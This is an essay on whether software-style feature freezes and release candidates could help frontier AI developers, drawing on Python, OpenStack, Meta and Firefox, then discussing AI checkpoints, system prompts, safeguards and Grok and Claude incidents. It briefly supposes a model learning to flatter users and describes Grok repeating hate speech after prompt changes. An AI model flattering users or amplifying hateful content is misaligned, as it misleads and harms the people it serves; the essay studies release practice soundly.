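# Feature freezes and release candidates as a model for releasing frontier AI

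## How software is frozen before release, and how an AI model is prepared for release

Many software projects impose a feature freeze well before they ship a new version. After the freeze, they accept only fixes and refuse new features and breaking changes (changes that stop existing programs from working). Later the project publishes a release candidate, a version that it will release unchanged unless testing finds a serious fault. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day, also alter and test a product until close to its launch, and some harmful behaviour is discovered only after the public has access. Whether a freeze would help these companies depends on what a freeze does in practice, which software projects have publicly documented in detail.

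### Python 3.15, from first alpha to final release

The programming language Python is a convenient example because its developers publish their rules and do much of their arguing in public. They release one feature version a year. Each version has a release manager, who runs the schedule and decides doubtful cases. Hugo van Kemenade was the release manager for 3.15. *PEP 790* (2025), his official schedule for that version, gives a development period of 17 months, so work on one version overlaps with the last months of work on the one before.

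| Stage | Date for 3.15 | What the project still accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Alphas 1 to 8 | 14 October 2025 to 7 April 2026 | Anything, including new features |
| Beta 1 (feature freeze) | 7 May 2026 | Bug fixes, tests and documentation |
| Betas 2 to 4 | 2 June, 23 June, 18 July | The same |
| Candidate 1 | 4 August | Clear bug fixes that another core developer has reviewed |
| Candidate 2 | September | The same |
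| Candidate 3 (unplanned) | 2 October | The same |
| Final | 9 October | Only the release manager may change the code |

Python's alpha releases don't restrict what can still be changed. According to *Development cycle* in the Python Developer's Guide, they serve mostly as a reminder to the core team to add new features and make changes in behaviour before the beta.

Beta 1 is the deadline for new features in a Python release. On the day, the release manager announced in a forum post, *Python 3.15.0 beta 1 is near!*, that he was locking the main branch, the shared copy of the code in which everyone works. Anyone with something urgent had to tell him at once. Other features would go into 3.16, and other fixes would wait for beta 2. Developers who were unsure whether their change counted as a feature, or who wanted an exception to the freeze, were to talk to him.

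A version cannot gain features after the freeze, but the release team warned in Python Insider's *Python 3.15.0 beta 1 is here!* (2026) that developers might still modify a feature, or in rare cases remove one, until the candidate phase began.

Feature work continues during the freeze. At beta 1, the project creates a separate branch for 3.15, and developers keep working on features for 3.16 in the main branch. A feature that misses the deadline can still be released a year later. Projects that release on a fixed schedule accept this delay so that the rest of the release can ship on time. *Managing to release early, often and on time in the OpenStack software* (2019), a case study of another large project, contrasts this approach with releases that wait for particular features, where one unfinished feature can hold up everything else.

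Python also has a narrower freeze on its binary interface, the low-level layout that compiled code relies on. Add-on packages written in languages such as C depend on this interface. The team aimed not to change it after beta 4, and in Python Insider's *Python 3.15.0 candidate 1 is here!* (2026) it promised no further changes for the whole life of 3.15. Maintainers could therefore build their packages against a candidate and expect them to work with the final version.

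Python's written rules require another core developer to review every fix in the candidate phase, even a copy-and-paste change. The fault should also be severe, such as a crash, and lesser ones wait for the next cycle. The number of changes suggests that practice is looser. *Python 3.15.0 candidate 2 is here!* (Python Insider, 2026) reports around 144 bug fixes, build improvements and documentation changes between the first two candidates, and around 156 more went in before the third. Some of those 300 or so changes only touched documentation, but the released version still clearly differed from the first candidate.

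Python also freezes for longer than most projects. In *Open Source Software Development Process*, Napoleão, Petrillo and Hallé (2020) reviewed 33 studies and described a typical freeze as lasting around 15 days, during which projects allow only serious bug fixes and security repairs. Python 3.15 spent 22 weeks between feature freeze and final release, more than nine of them in the candidate phase.

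### What holds up a release

The final version of Python 3.15 was due on 1 October 2026. Van Kemenade logged the day as it happened in *Releasing Python 3.15.0* (2026). Two checks had to pass before he could publish the release.

The automated tests had to pass on the most important platforms. At first he could not see the results because a bad upgrade had taken down the server that displays them. When the server came back, it showed one failure, a test that had timed out. He judged the test unreliable and reran it, and it passed.

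*GitHub labels* in the Python Developer's Guide defines a release blocker as an issue that will hold the release unless somebody fixes it. The volunteers who sort incoming reports can attach the label, and the release manager decides whether it stays. The rules set no numerical threshold. On 1 October, the list of release blockers had four issues. One was trivial, a reminder to change the tense of some documentation. The other three were late issues about lazy imports, a headline feature of Python 3.15 that delays loading a piece of code until the program needs it.

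In *Python 3.15.0 candidate 3 is here!* (2026), van Kemenade explained why he published a third candidate and moved the final release back when he could have merged the three fixes and shipped the same day. He thought the fixes belonged in the final version and that people needed time to test them. One fix would not merge into the 3.15 branch at first because it relied on tests that existed only in the main branch, so those tests had to be added to the 3.15 branch too.

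On 9 October no blockers remained and the tests passed on every test machine. Python 3.15.0 was released that day with 5,643 commits, or recorded changes, from 1,012 contributors (van Kemenade, *Python 3.15.0 (final) is here!*, 2026). Three faults in one feature had delayed the whole release by eight days. The delay pushed it past 6 October, the date Fedora, a Linux distribution that includes Python, had set for its own final freeze. Fedora's *Python 3.15* change plan treated candidate 1 as final for Fedora's purposes and provided for a freeze exception to bring in the final version if it was late.

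Python leaves it to judgement whether a fix calls for a new release candidate. In September 2024, version 3.13 had been through all its betas and two candidates when a report showed that Sphinx, a widely used documentation tool, ran much slower on it than on 3.12. One developer put the slowdown at 30%. The cause was a new garbage collector, the part of Python that reclaims memory a program has finished with. In the forum thread *Incremental GC and pushing back the 3.13.0 release*, Thomas Wouters, the release manager for 3.13, proposed restoring the old collector. He thought this less risky than patching the new one, since the old code was familiar and little around it had changed. But he called the change drastic and would not make it without another candidate. He wrote that a week was short but long enough to find any obvious problem.

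### Freezing some parts and not others

OpenStack, which NASA and the hosting company Rackspace started in 2010, is free software for running cloud data centres. Its teams freeze each release in stages. OpenStack's *2026.2 Hibiscus Release Schedule* covered the 26 weeks up to 30 September 2026 and contained several freezes, each with its own scope.

Most of OpenStack's shared libraries were to have their final releases the week before the main freeze, so that the services built on them had time to adjust. Feature work was to stop on 27 August. A requirements freeze began the same day, allowing only critical changes to the list of outside packages that OpenStack depends on, because the people who prepare OpenStack for Linux distributions needed time to catch up. Reviewers were also to reject changes to user-facing messages from that date. Once a project issued its first release candidate,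 in the week of 7 September, ideally no messages would change at all, so that translators could finish.

Each of these freezes protects work that people have already done or are about to do. Rewording an error message may be harmless to the code, but it makes the message's translation in every language out of date. The *Managing to release early* study also lists a stricter type, the code freeze, in which developers need permission for any change, including bug fixes.

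Who can grant an exception depends on what is late and how close the release is. A project's team lead can let in a late feature. For a late library, the release and requirements teams weigh the risk of a regression, meaning that the change breaks something that used to work. In the last week, only the release team can let anything through. OpenStack's *Release Management* guide says that every cycle has a few "must have" features that miss the deadline, but that admitting them means more work, less time to test and fix the candidates, and a worse release.

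During a freeze, even a change that seems harmless can need discussion or a formal exception. In a chat log hosted by OpenDev (2026), a developer asked on 26 August 2026 whether a library change needed an exception if it only added something and carried little or no risk of regressions. A colleague replied that the change needed at least some discussion because the library freeze had passed the week before. After the end of the current week, it would need a formal exception, and he did not know whether the team would grant one.

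### The two purposes of a freeze

A freeze is meant to reduce the number of new faults. Any change can cause a regression, and if the change is made in the last week before release, there is little time for anyone to notice. The OpenStack study found that the release team also used freezes to shift developers from building their own components to making the whole system work together.

The other purpose is to ensure that test results still apply to the version that ships. If the software changes after a test, the result is only a guess about the new version. OpenStack meets this purpose exactly, because on release day its release team gives each project's last candidate the final version number and changes nothing else. Apertis, a Linux distribution for embedded devices, comes close by a different method. In its *release schedule* for v2026pre, the first candidate on 19 November 2025 closed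 the code to all changes, and two weeks of testing followed. If a required test failed, the team would fix the fault, build a new candidate, test again and accept the delay.

The two purposes usually lead to the same decision, but they conflicted in the 3.13 thread. Although the new collector was being removed, developers still had to choose a threshold, the number that controls how often the collector runs. It had been 700 for many years until somebody raised it during the development of 3.13. One developer first gave the new value as 5,000, then checked and found 2,000. He advised going back to 700 as the safe choice, trusting long experience with that setting. Another replied that the safe choice was to keep the value used in the betas and release candidates, because testers had run that combination. Developers of any product that changes late will face the same disagreement.

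### How an AI model reaches release

An AI model also passes through stages, but most of what changes between them is its weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how it responds. Developers first set the weights by training a neural network to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. The result, called a base model, can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous ones.

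Post-training is all the further training that turns the base model into the released one. One part is fine-tuning, in which developers change the model's weights by training it on additional material, such as examples of good answers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or automated graders score them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The same rounds of training may teach a model to write better code, use tools, adopt a certain tone and refuse requests for help with weapons. Because developers add features and fixes through the same process, it is harder than in Python to say where a feature freeze would fall.

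During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment, and compare them. They eventually choose one to release. That checkpoint is the closest equivalent to a release candidate, provided they intend to release it unchanged.

Safety testing runs alongside training. Testers measure whether the model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system, whether it refuses requests it should refuse, and whether it deceives people or goes beyond its instructions. They also run red-teaming exercises, in which people or other models try to provoke bad behaviour. An automated test may finish in hours, while a study with outside experts can take weeks. If training continues in the meantime, the results of slower tests apply to an older checkpoint. A late change can then spoil the testers' finished work, as it can for OpenStack's translators.

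Users always interact with more than the model's weights. The developer also writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message, and adds safeguards against harmful use. The developer trains some safeguards into the model and runs others beside it, such as a classifier, a smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. An engineer can change how the product behaves in an afternoon by rewriting the system prompt, without changing any weights.

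At launch, the developer usually publishes a report on the model's testing and risks, called a system card, and serves the model as a named, fixed version, called a snapshot. Customers may instead use an alias, a name that stays the same when the developer switches it to a different snapshot. Some developers give a few users access before everyone else.

### Four sources of late-discovered harm

A late-discovered harm is a harmful behaviour that people recognise only after general release. Such harms have four sources, and a freeze affects each one differently.

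The simplest source is a late change before release. Suppose a developer learns in the final week that a model refuses too many harmless medical questions, and runs one more round of fine-tuning. The new checkpoint is more helpful but also answers some questions about poisons that the old one refused. If nobody repeats the safety tests, the public will discover this before the developer does. A freeze addresses this source directly by either blocking the change or, as with the lazy-import fixes in Python 3.15, making it wait for another round of testing.

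A fault can also enter the software long before the freeze and get past the tests. The garbage collector that slowed Sphinx was added during the alphas, according to the official notice, *Python 3.13.0rc3* (2024). That time, the problem was found in the candidate phase. But developers then shipped the collector in version 3.14 and removed it in 3.14.5 after reports that it put heavy pressure on memory in working systems, according to Linux Compatible's *Python 3.14.5 Release Candidate* (2026). A participant in the 2024 thread had pointed out the weakness: "Betas and RCs just don't get tested much." A freeze helps with this kind of fault only by giving people time to test a version that isn't changing, and someone has to use that time to test it. The AI counterpart would be a model that learned to flatter its users midway through post-training, at a company that had no test for flattery.

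Some harm comes from a use nobody foresaw. The Python developers worried about programs that rely on the garbage collector to close files and network connections. A change in the collector's timing could make such a program run out of resources, though one developer said he would usually call the reliance a bug. No test plan covers every unforeseen use, and an AI model that accepts any request in ordinary language has far more of them. A person can use a product sold for office work as a therapist, for example. Holding the model fixed for another month does little to reveal such uses unless new kinds of users try it in that time.

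The remaining source is a change made after release. The developer may put a new snapshot behind an alias, edit the system prompt or loosen a classifier, and a customer may connect the model to tools that it never had in testing. In software, too, someone other than the developer can make the change. Engineers at Meta found new garbage-collection thresholds that suited several of the company's Python programs, and one of them then applied the settings to all of its Python programs. At least a dozen services began running out of memory and crashing, so he reversed the change. In autumn 2026 Apple changed how macOS behaved in a new version, and the Python team warned that some graphical programs might hang, apparently under every current version of Python, including versions that had been stable for years. A freeze that ends on release day cannot prevent any of these changes. Python keeps a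 milder freeze in place after release. A released version takes only bug fixes, test improvements and documentation edits unless the developers have first discussed an exception, and updates to it must not break compatibility.

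## What freezes have done for software quality

Freezes are an old practice, but few researchers have measured whether they reduce faults. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes the research literature as scant and reports finding only one paper that explicitly defined a code freeze. It also notes that researchers rarely run controlled experiments on software quality, because a serious fault can do too much damage. Existing studies therefore compare one period with another, trace faults through old records, or simulate a project on a computer.

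### Freezing only the riskiest changes

Mockus and colleagues studied freezes at Meta, where all developers work on one shared copy of the code and the company sends batches of changes to users three times a day. A freeze there interrupts everyone, whereas Python's developers can freeze one branch and keep adding features in another. Meta also doesn't have one big release to protect. It freezes code when an outage would do unusual damage, as on holidays with heavy traffic, or when few engineers are at work to repair one, as on weekends. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, describe this as a pause or delay, unlike the traditional freeze on a release branch.

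Meta's early freezes blocked every change unless the engineer got an exception. Engineers objected that they couldn't even change internal tools, where a fault would never reach a user. Meta then had experts in each area list the code they considered most dangerous. It blocked changes to some of that code, and for other parts it asked the engineer to give a reason and sometimes get an expert's approval. Researchers then replaced these lists with statistical models.

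The models depend on unusually good records. Meta investigates every outage and writes down what triggered it, including the exact code change if there was one. The researchers used a year of these records to fit a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns several measurements into a probability, and tested it on a separate six months of records.

Their file model uses five measurements of each file: whether an earlier change to it caused an outage, how often developers have changed it, how long it is, how much of it the automated tests cover, and whether it belongs to a core service. A change receives the score of the riskiest file it touches. The change model scores the change itself and also considers factors such as the number of files and reviewers involved and the author's experience with that code. Before each freeze, Meta decides what share of changes it is willing to hold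 back, then sets the threshold at the score that only that share of recent changes exceeded.

The experts' lists would have held back 27.3% of changes, so the researchers tested their models at that rate. The last three rows below come from Abreu and colleagues, who tested a later version of the regression on different data.

| Method of choosing changes | Share of changes held back | Share of outages caught |
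|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.3% | about 27% |
| Experts' lists | 27.3% | 38% |
| File model | 27.3% | 56% |
| Change model | 27.3% | 60.8% |
| Later regression model | 5% | 18.7% |
| Later regression model | 10% | 27.9% |
| Later regression model | 50% | 84.6% |

The experts beat chance by only about 11 percentage points, and the models did much better. The abstract describes the gain as unfreezing 2 and 2.5 times more changes, which is misleading because the comparison kept the number of frozen changes equal. Those figures are ratios of the odds of catching an outage. The simpler file model did at least as well as the change model when Meta held back less than about 20% of changes.

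Even with a good model, holding back half of all changes would still have let through the causes of about 15% of outages. Nearly all the changes held back would have been harmless, since only a tiny share of changes cause an outage. Abreu and colleagues improved on this with a language model that reads the code change itself, fine-tuned on past changes that had or had not caused outages. It caught about 1.4 times as many outages as the regression when 5% of changes were held back and 1.5 times as many at 10%, though at 50% there was little room for improvement.

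In Meta's data, changes with more reviewers and better-tested code were more likely to cause outages. Engineers can often sense which code is dangerous and give it more scrutiny, but some faults still get through. Mockus and colleagues therefore do not conclude that reviewing and testing are harmful. All the evidence in this field calls for similar caution, including the evidence on freezes. A company imposes a freeze when it expects trouble, so a simple comparison of frozen and unfrozen weeks could make a useful freeze look harmful.

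Meta's rule also sorts changes by risk instead of by the usual distinction between fixes and features. A low-risk feature goes straight in during a freeze, while a high-risk fix has to wait or be justified. An AI developer could in principle sort late changes the same way, but it would need a comparable record of which past changes caused which harms.

### Meta's results in use

The file model had its first major test over three days in July 2023, when Meta's traffic broke records. It flagged 26% of changes. Engineers got about a third of those through by choosing a reason from an approved list, and about 17% of all changes had to wait until the three days ended. Mockus and colleagues report no outages in one passage and no major outages in others. Three days is a short time, and they do not say how many outages Meta would normally have expected in that time.

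The larger test was the 2023 winter holiday period, which began in mid-November and included several freezes. By then Meta was using the change model. It held back 16% of changes, and 5.7% went in after the engineer gave a reason. Compared with the previous winter, 42% more changes went in, outages fell by 52%, and the cost of dealing with them fell by 47%. Outages per change fell by about two thirds.

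This is an impressive result, but it does not show that freezing code prevents outages, because Meta also had a freeze the winter before. The newer freeze was selective and let more changes through, so the result is better evidence for choosing carefully what to freeze than for freezing more. The comparison covers only two winters, and anything else that changed at Meta between them could have contributed. The researchers give percentages but not the number of outages, so it is hard to judge how much of the fall could be luck. Nearly all of them worked at Meta, and they helped build the system they were evaluating.

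It is also unclear how many outages Meta prevented and how many it postponed. In the historical tests, an outage counted as caught if the model would have flagged the change that caused it. In practice, an engineer whose change is flagged on a Friday can wait until Monday. Mockus and colleagues say that the main purpose of weekend freezes is to delay outages until weekdays. A longer freeze may also prompt engineers to make a change safer, but the study has no figures for the weeks after the winter freeze, when the delayed changes went in.

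For Meta, delaying an outage is useful in itself because more engineers are around to deal with it later. A team preparing a release needs a freeze to reduce the number of faults in the version it is about to publish, and Meta's figures do not measure that.

### Faults in fixes admitted late

Most freezes still allow fixes, and a fix can break something else. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (Castelluccio, An and Khomh, 2017) measured how often this happened at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser.

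At the time, a Firefox feature normally took 18 weeks to reach the public. It spent up to six weeks in a development channel called Nightly, then six weeks in each of two stabilisation channels, Aurora and Beta. Mozilla's written rules barred new features from both stabilisation channels. A developer who thought a change could not wait could ask a release manager to copy it directly into Aurora, Beta or the version already in public use. Mozilla called this an uplift, and it worked much like a freeze exception.

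Developers made 7,267 of these requests between September 2014 and August 2016. Managers accepted most of them, including 2,384 of the 2,614 changes proposed for Beta and 231 of the 285 proposed for the public version. Despite the rule, adding or removing a feature was among the five most common reasons for an uplift to Beta.

About 8% of the admitted changes caused a regression. The rate was 8.8% in Aurora, 8.3% in Beta and 7.9% in the public version, so it barely fell as the rules became stricter. The stricter rules may still have helped, since the last fixes before a release may also be the most urgent and difficult. If each fix independently carried an 8% risk, a release with 20 late fixes would have about an 80% chance of introducing at least one regression.

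Size was the only characteristic that separated harmful changes from harmless ones in all three channels. In Beta, the median harmful change was 141 lines long and the median harmless one was 32. In the public version, the figures were 108 and 27.

In Aurora and Beta, the changes that caused regressions tended to have more experienced developers and reviewers. The release managers guessed that these people get the hardest problems. One said that "if you call in the big guns, then it's a warning sign". The managers were also surprised at how often fixes for crashes and security holes caused regressions, and they suspected that developers had rushed them.

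In Aurora, Mozilla's managers tended to accept newer changes than the ones they rejected, although they believed they favoured changes that had already spent some time in Nightly, where early users could find problems. Among the changes developers asked to uplift, the median accepted one had been in Nightly for 0.4 days and the median rejected one for three days. This is probably because managers accepted almost everything in the first four weeks of the Aurora period, including changes less than a day old.

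The 8% figure does not show that late fixes were more dangerous than ordinary ones, because the researchers did not calculate the same rate for changes that took the normal route. Some of the regressions may never have reached the public, because testers had up to 12 more weeks to find a fault that entered through Aurora. The researchers also had to infer which change caused each fault by checking who had last edited the lines that a later fix altered. Mockus and colleagues warn that such inference can be very inaccurate. Meta avoided the need for inference by recording the cause of each outage at the time.

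The Firefox data weaken a common assumption behind feature freezes, that any fix is safe enough to accept late. A small feature may well be safer than a large fix.

### The rush before the deadline

Developers also respond to the deadline that a freeze sets. Linux developers have a two-week window to request that their changes go into the next version. The stabilisation period that follows lasted 62 days on average, according to Mockus and colleagues. Google moved Chrome's code from development to beta, and from beta to the stable version, at six-week intervals.

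Rahman and Rigby studied both projects. Castelluccio and colleagues summarise the study's main finding as a "rush to release", in which the number of changes rose just before a new version entered stabilisation, as developers added their last features. Projects also often let experienced developers make changes at that point and put them directly into the version being stabilised.

So a freeze moves much of the hurried work to an earlier date. That is still an improvement if testing follows, because a feature rushed in before a 62-day stabilisation period gets two months of testing, while one finished the night before release gets none. If the freeze is short or nobody tests the frozen version, the rush may cancel much of the benefit. The size of this effect is unknown, because we cannot infer how many more faults were introduced from a rise in the number of changes.

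The rush apparently occurred in Chrome too, even though a feature that missed one release could go into the next one only six weeks later.

### A simulation of different freeze lengths

Companies are unlikely to build the same product several times to find the best freeze length, but a simulation can do this cheaply. Herbold included freeze length in a simulation published in October 2026 in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* His main question was how a software team should divide its money between human developers and AI agents.

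He simulated two years of work in weekly steps for 432 scenarios, with different assumptions about the developers, the agents, the pace of the project and the cost of bugs. In each scenario, a search program looked for the team that delivered features at the lowest total cost, counting salaries, agents and bugs that reached users. The team could release every 1, 2, 4 or 13 weeks, and could freeze features for up to two weeks before each release.

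The cheapest team used a two-week freeze in 99.1% of scenarios and released every four weeks in 88.9%, so it was typically frozen half the time. The simulation didn't include freezes longer than two weeks, so it doesn't show whether three or four weeks would have been cheaper still.

The result looks like strong support for freezes, but it follows largely from the assumptions:

- Only new features introduce bugs. Fixing a bug never directly creates another one, although about 8% of Firefox's late changes did.
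- Outside a freeze, reviewers look only at the current week's code. During a freeze, they look again at everything written since the last release. The middle setting for code review is an 82% chance of finding a bug, before the model allows for workload and messy code. One review at that rate misses 18% of bugs, and two independent reviews miss about 3%.
- A bug that reaches users costs the same whether the team repairs it in an hour or a month, so a team gains nothing from being able to reverse a bad release quickly.
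- A finished feature can wait for the end of a freeze at no cost, provided the team delivers at least 98% of the requested features over the two years.

Herbold acknowledges that the second assumption is optimistic, since a reviewer who misses a bug once is likely to miss it again. He defends it partly by arguing that a team could use different AI models for the two reviews. But a team could also arrange a second review without a freeze, and his simulation does not include that option.

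With these assumptions, the simulation includes most of the benefits of a freeze and leaves out its main drawbacks. It still shows that stopping to inspect again is worthwhile when bugs are as expensive as it assumes and a second inspection finds many that the first one missed. In the simulation, a major bug costs from $25,000 in a simple web application to $7 million in a medical device. The benefit comes from the extra inspection and repair, so a team that froze its code and did neither would gain very little.

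### Freezes or small, frequent releases

Many software engineers think long freezes are a mistake. They would rather release each small change soon after it is ready, give it to a few users first, watch for problems and reverse it quickly if something breaks. They argue that a fault is easier to trace in a release with three changes than in one that follows a freeze, when all the changes that have piled up ship together. No freeze, however long, will reveal uses that nobody foresaw. A freeze is meant to reduce the number of faults that reach users, while frequent releases with quick rollback are meant to reduce the harm from each fault.

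Firefox is the best-known test of faster releases. Mozilla changed to a six-week cycle in 2011, and Khomh and colleagues compared versions from before and after the change. According to Castelluccio and colleagues, Khomh's team found that the faster cycle did not produce significantly more bugs after release and that developers fixed those bugs faster, but that users ran into bugs sooner after starting the program. In *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021), Jansen, Abou Khalil and colleagues describe the same research as showing that faster releases improve quality, which seems too generous given the mixed results.

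Firefox still had a freeze under the new schedule, so even a clearly positive result would not have counted against freezes. A feature normally spent 12 weeks in Aurora and Beta before public release. Mozilla released more often by overlapping its versions, with developers adding features to one while testers worked on another. The Firefox studies show that a project can release every six weeks and keep a long stabilisation period.

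Faster releases did not always get repairs to users sooner. Da Costa and colleagues examined 72,114 Firefox issue reports. According to a summary by Jansen and colleagues, they found that developers fixed issues faster after Firefox sped up its releases, but the fixes took longer to appear in a release. This weakens the argument that frequent releases are safer because repairs arrive quickly. Results were better at the Eclipse project, which makes programming tools. Its developers assigned and fixed bugs faster after it moved from yearly to quarterly releases.

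A study of the 50 most popular games on the Steam platform found that games with rapid releases had a higher proportion of urgent updates. That could mean these games had more serious faults, or that their developers responded faster.

Jansen and colleagues looked for a more general pattern in 420 GitHub projects that released, on average, every 5 to 35 days. They identified about 328,000 bug reports and tested whether the length of the release cycle was related to how quickly developers assigned and fixed bugs, what share they fixed, or how many bugs survived from one release to the next. They found no statistically significant difference in any of these, and the result held when they grouped the release lengths differently.

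This is weak evidence that lengthening a two-week cycle to four weeks brings no benefit. It does not settle the argument about freezes, because the researchers did not record which projects used one or how many faults reached users. They also warn that the result may not apply to projects with longer cycles. Developers may choose the cycle that suits their project, which could hide an effect that a forced change would reveal.

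The evidence for making changes small is somewhat better. In Firefox, large changes were much more likely to be harmful, and at Meta the amount of code involved was among the stronger predictors of an outage. But a project can keep its changes small with or without a freeze.

There is less direct evidence for quick rollback. Rahman and colleagues found that feature toggles, switches that turn off part of a program without a new release, could effectively disable faulty urgent changes. Meta uses similar switches. It also has another engineer review each change, runs automated tests and tries the change on a small part of the system before releasing it widely. Critics of freezes recommend these practices, but Meta still freezes its riskiest changes over the holidays, evidently because it does not trust rollback to be enough when traffic is heavy and many engineers are away.

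None of these studies compares similar projects with and without a freeze and counts the faults that reach users.

The data support selective freezes over indiscriminate ones and suggest that a project can release more often without more bugs. They do not show whether a long freeze or frequent releases with a good rollback system is safer.

Whether to freeze a release for testing probably depends on how quickly someone would notice a fault and how much of the damage they could undo. A website outage is usually obvious within minutes and ends when an engineer reverses the change, so a company can leave some of these faults to be found in use. If a release exposes users' private messages, restoring the old version stops the leak but does not make the messages private again. Developers have a much stronger reason to stop and test for faults like this before release.

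## What would have to be held fixed in an AI system

A copy of Python 3.15.0 on a user's computer stays the same until the user updates it. Most people use a frontier AI model by sending requests over the internet to servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. Whoever runs the servers can change the product at any time without telling users or asking them to install anything. They can also change it a great deal without altering the weights.

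A freeze on the weights alone would let a developer swap one product for another just before release, because the same weights can be sold with different safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this with two products in June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with some of these safeguards removed, and at first only a small group of security specialists and infrastructure companies could use it. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 on cyberattack tasks, the classifiers stopped the model from making any progress,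 though nobody in those tests tried to get round them.

### The parts of a deployed system

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists the changes that a company can make to an AI product after release. Some alter the model's weights or the precision with which the servers store them, and others alter the system around the model. A company's chatbot may also differ from its API, the interface through which customers' own programs use the model. The table covers the main parts, with rough times that leave out any testing.

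| Part | What it affects | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model responds to a given input | The developer, or anyone with a copy if the weights are public | Days or weeks for new training; minutes to switch to an existing snapshot |
| Numerical precision and serving code | How the servers do the model's arithmetic and choose each word | Whoever runs the servers, and the makers of the chips and their software | Hours or days |
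| System prompt | The model's standing instructions | The developer's staff, and customers who build products on the model | Minutes |
| Safeguards beside the model | Which requests and answers the system blocks | The developer or the cloud company | Minutes for a setting; days or more for a new classifier |
| Retrieval | Which documents the model reads before it answers | The developer, the customer and the documents' authors | Continuously |
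| Tools | What the model can do besides write | The developer, the customer and the tool's owner | Minutes |
| Routing | Which model or server handles a request | The developer | Minutes |
| Computing budget | How long the model reasons before it answers | The developer, and often the user | Minutes |

The weights are the slowest part of the system to change, and new training can have unintended side effects. They are also the easiest part to keep fixed, because a developer can save a copy and keep using it.

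Numerical precision would also have to be held fixed. A server can store each weight with more or fewer digits. Using fewer saves memory and time but introduces rounding errors, which can change the model's answers. Companies that host the same model may choose different precisions. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI, a hosting company, served OpenAI's public model gpt-oss-120b in a format that uses about four bits per weight. Another host, Groq, served the same weights without disclosing its precision.

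Retrieval is the hardest part to freeze. The product searches a collection of documents, or the live web, and adds what it finds to the model's input. The result can change because someone outside the developer's control edited a web page. Testers can use a saved set of documents to keep their tests consistent, but users' results will depend on what the sources contain at the time.

Everything else in the system matters more when the model has tools, because a model with access to the computer can delete a file that a model in a chat window could only suggest deleting.

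### Changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, misbehaved three times in 2025 after changes to its instructions.

In February, users noticed a line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation (Fortune, 2025). The company removed it once users pointed it out. Babuschkin thought the episode showed the system working as it should, because anyone could read the prompt.

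At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's system prompt again. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated things, such as a baseball player's salary or the name of a streaming service. This went on for several hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI said whoever made the change had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without a review, and have a team monitor for bad answers around the clock.

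Less than two months later it happened again in a different way. Late on 7 July, xAI updated code that ran before a post reached the model. The update added a set of old instructions the company had stopped using. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the bot off, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI's engineers experimented with the instructions to find the cause, and blamed three lines that together led Grok to repeat and reinforce hate speech from earlier posts in a thread (findings reproduced in Willison, 2025). One was an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another was to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the answer. The third began, "Reply to the post just like a human". A reviewer might well have approved the last two, and the problem would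 have appeared only when somebody tried them on hateful posts.

These are xAI's own explanations, and a company would probably rather blame a bad update than a bad model. But the timing fits, and xAI said its other services using Grok models were unaffected. It also said it tests each new model by itself, then again after connecting it to the bot with its special prompt. The July update changed that combination after those tests.

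A freeze on the prompt might have prevented the February and May changes, but only if it had locked the prompt, as Python's release manager locks the main branch. A written rule would not have stopped someone who was already bypassing review. The July case would have needed a wider freeze, because locking the prompt file is not enough if other code can add to the instructions before they reach the model.

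### Worse answers from the same weights

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes how three overlapping faults in the software that served the company's models made them worse in August 2025. Anthropic ran Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, each of which needed its own adjustments.

The longest-lasting fault was in routing. From 5 August, the system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version with room for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how engineers spread traffic across servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% on 31 August. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. *Model output quality*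 (2025), Anthropic's public log of the incident, dates this fault from 5 August to 4 September.

Another fault came from a wrong setting on the servers with Google chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.

The remaining fault involved numerical precision. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, first calculating a probability for every possible token. The server keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99, then picks one of them at random. Anthropic's models calculated the probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the Google chips were built for 32-bit numbers, so the software that translated the code for the chips converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Different steps could then give different results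 for which token was most likely, and that token was sometimes left out of the selection.

Anthropic had noticed a symptom of this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause, and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending partly on how many requests the server was handling together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of speed.

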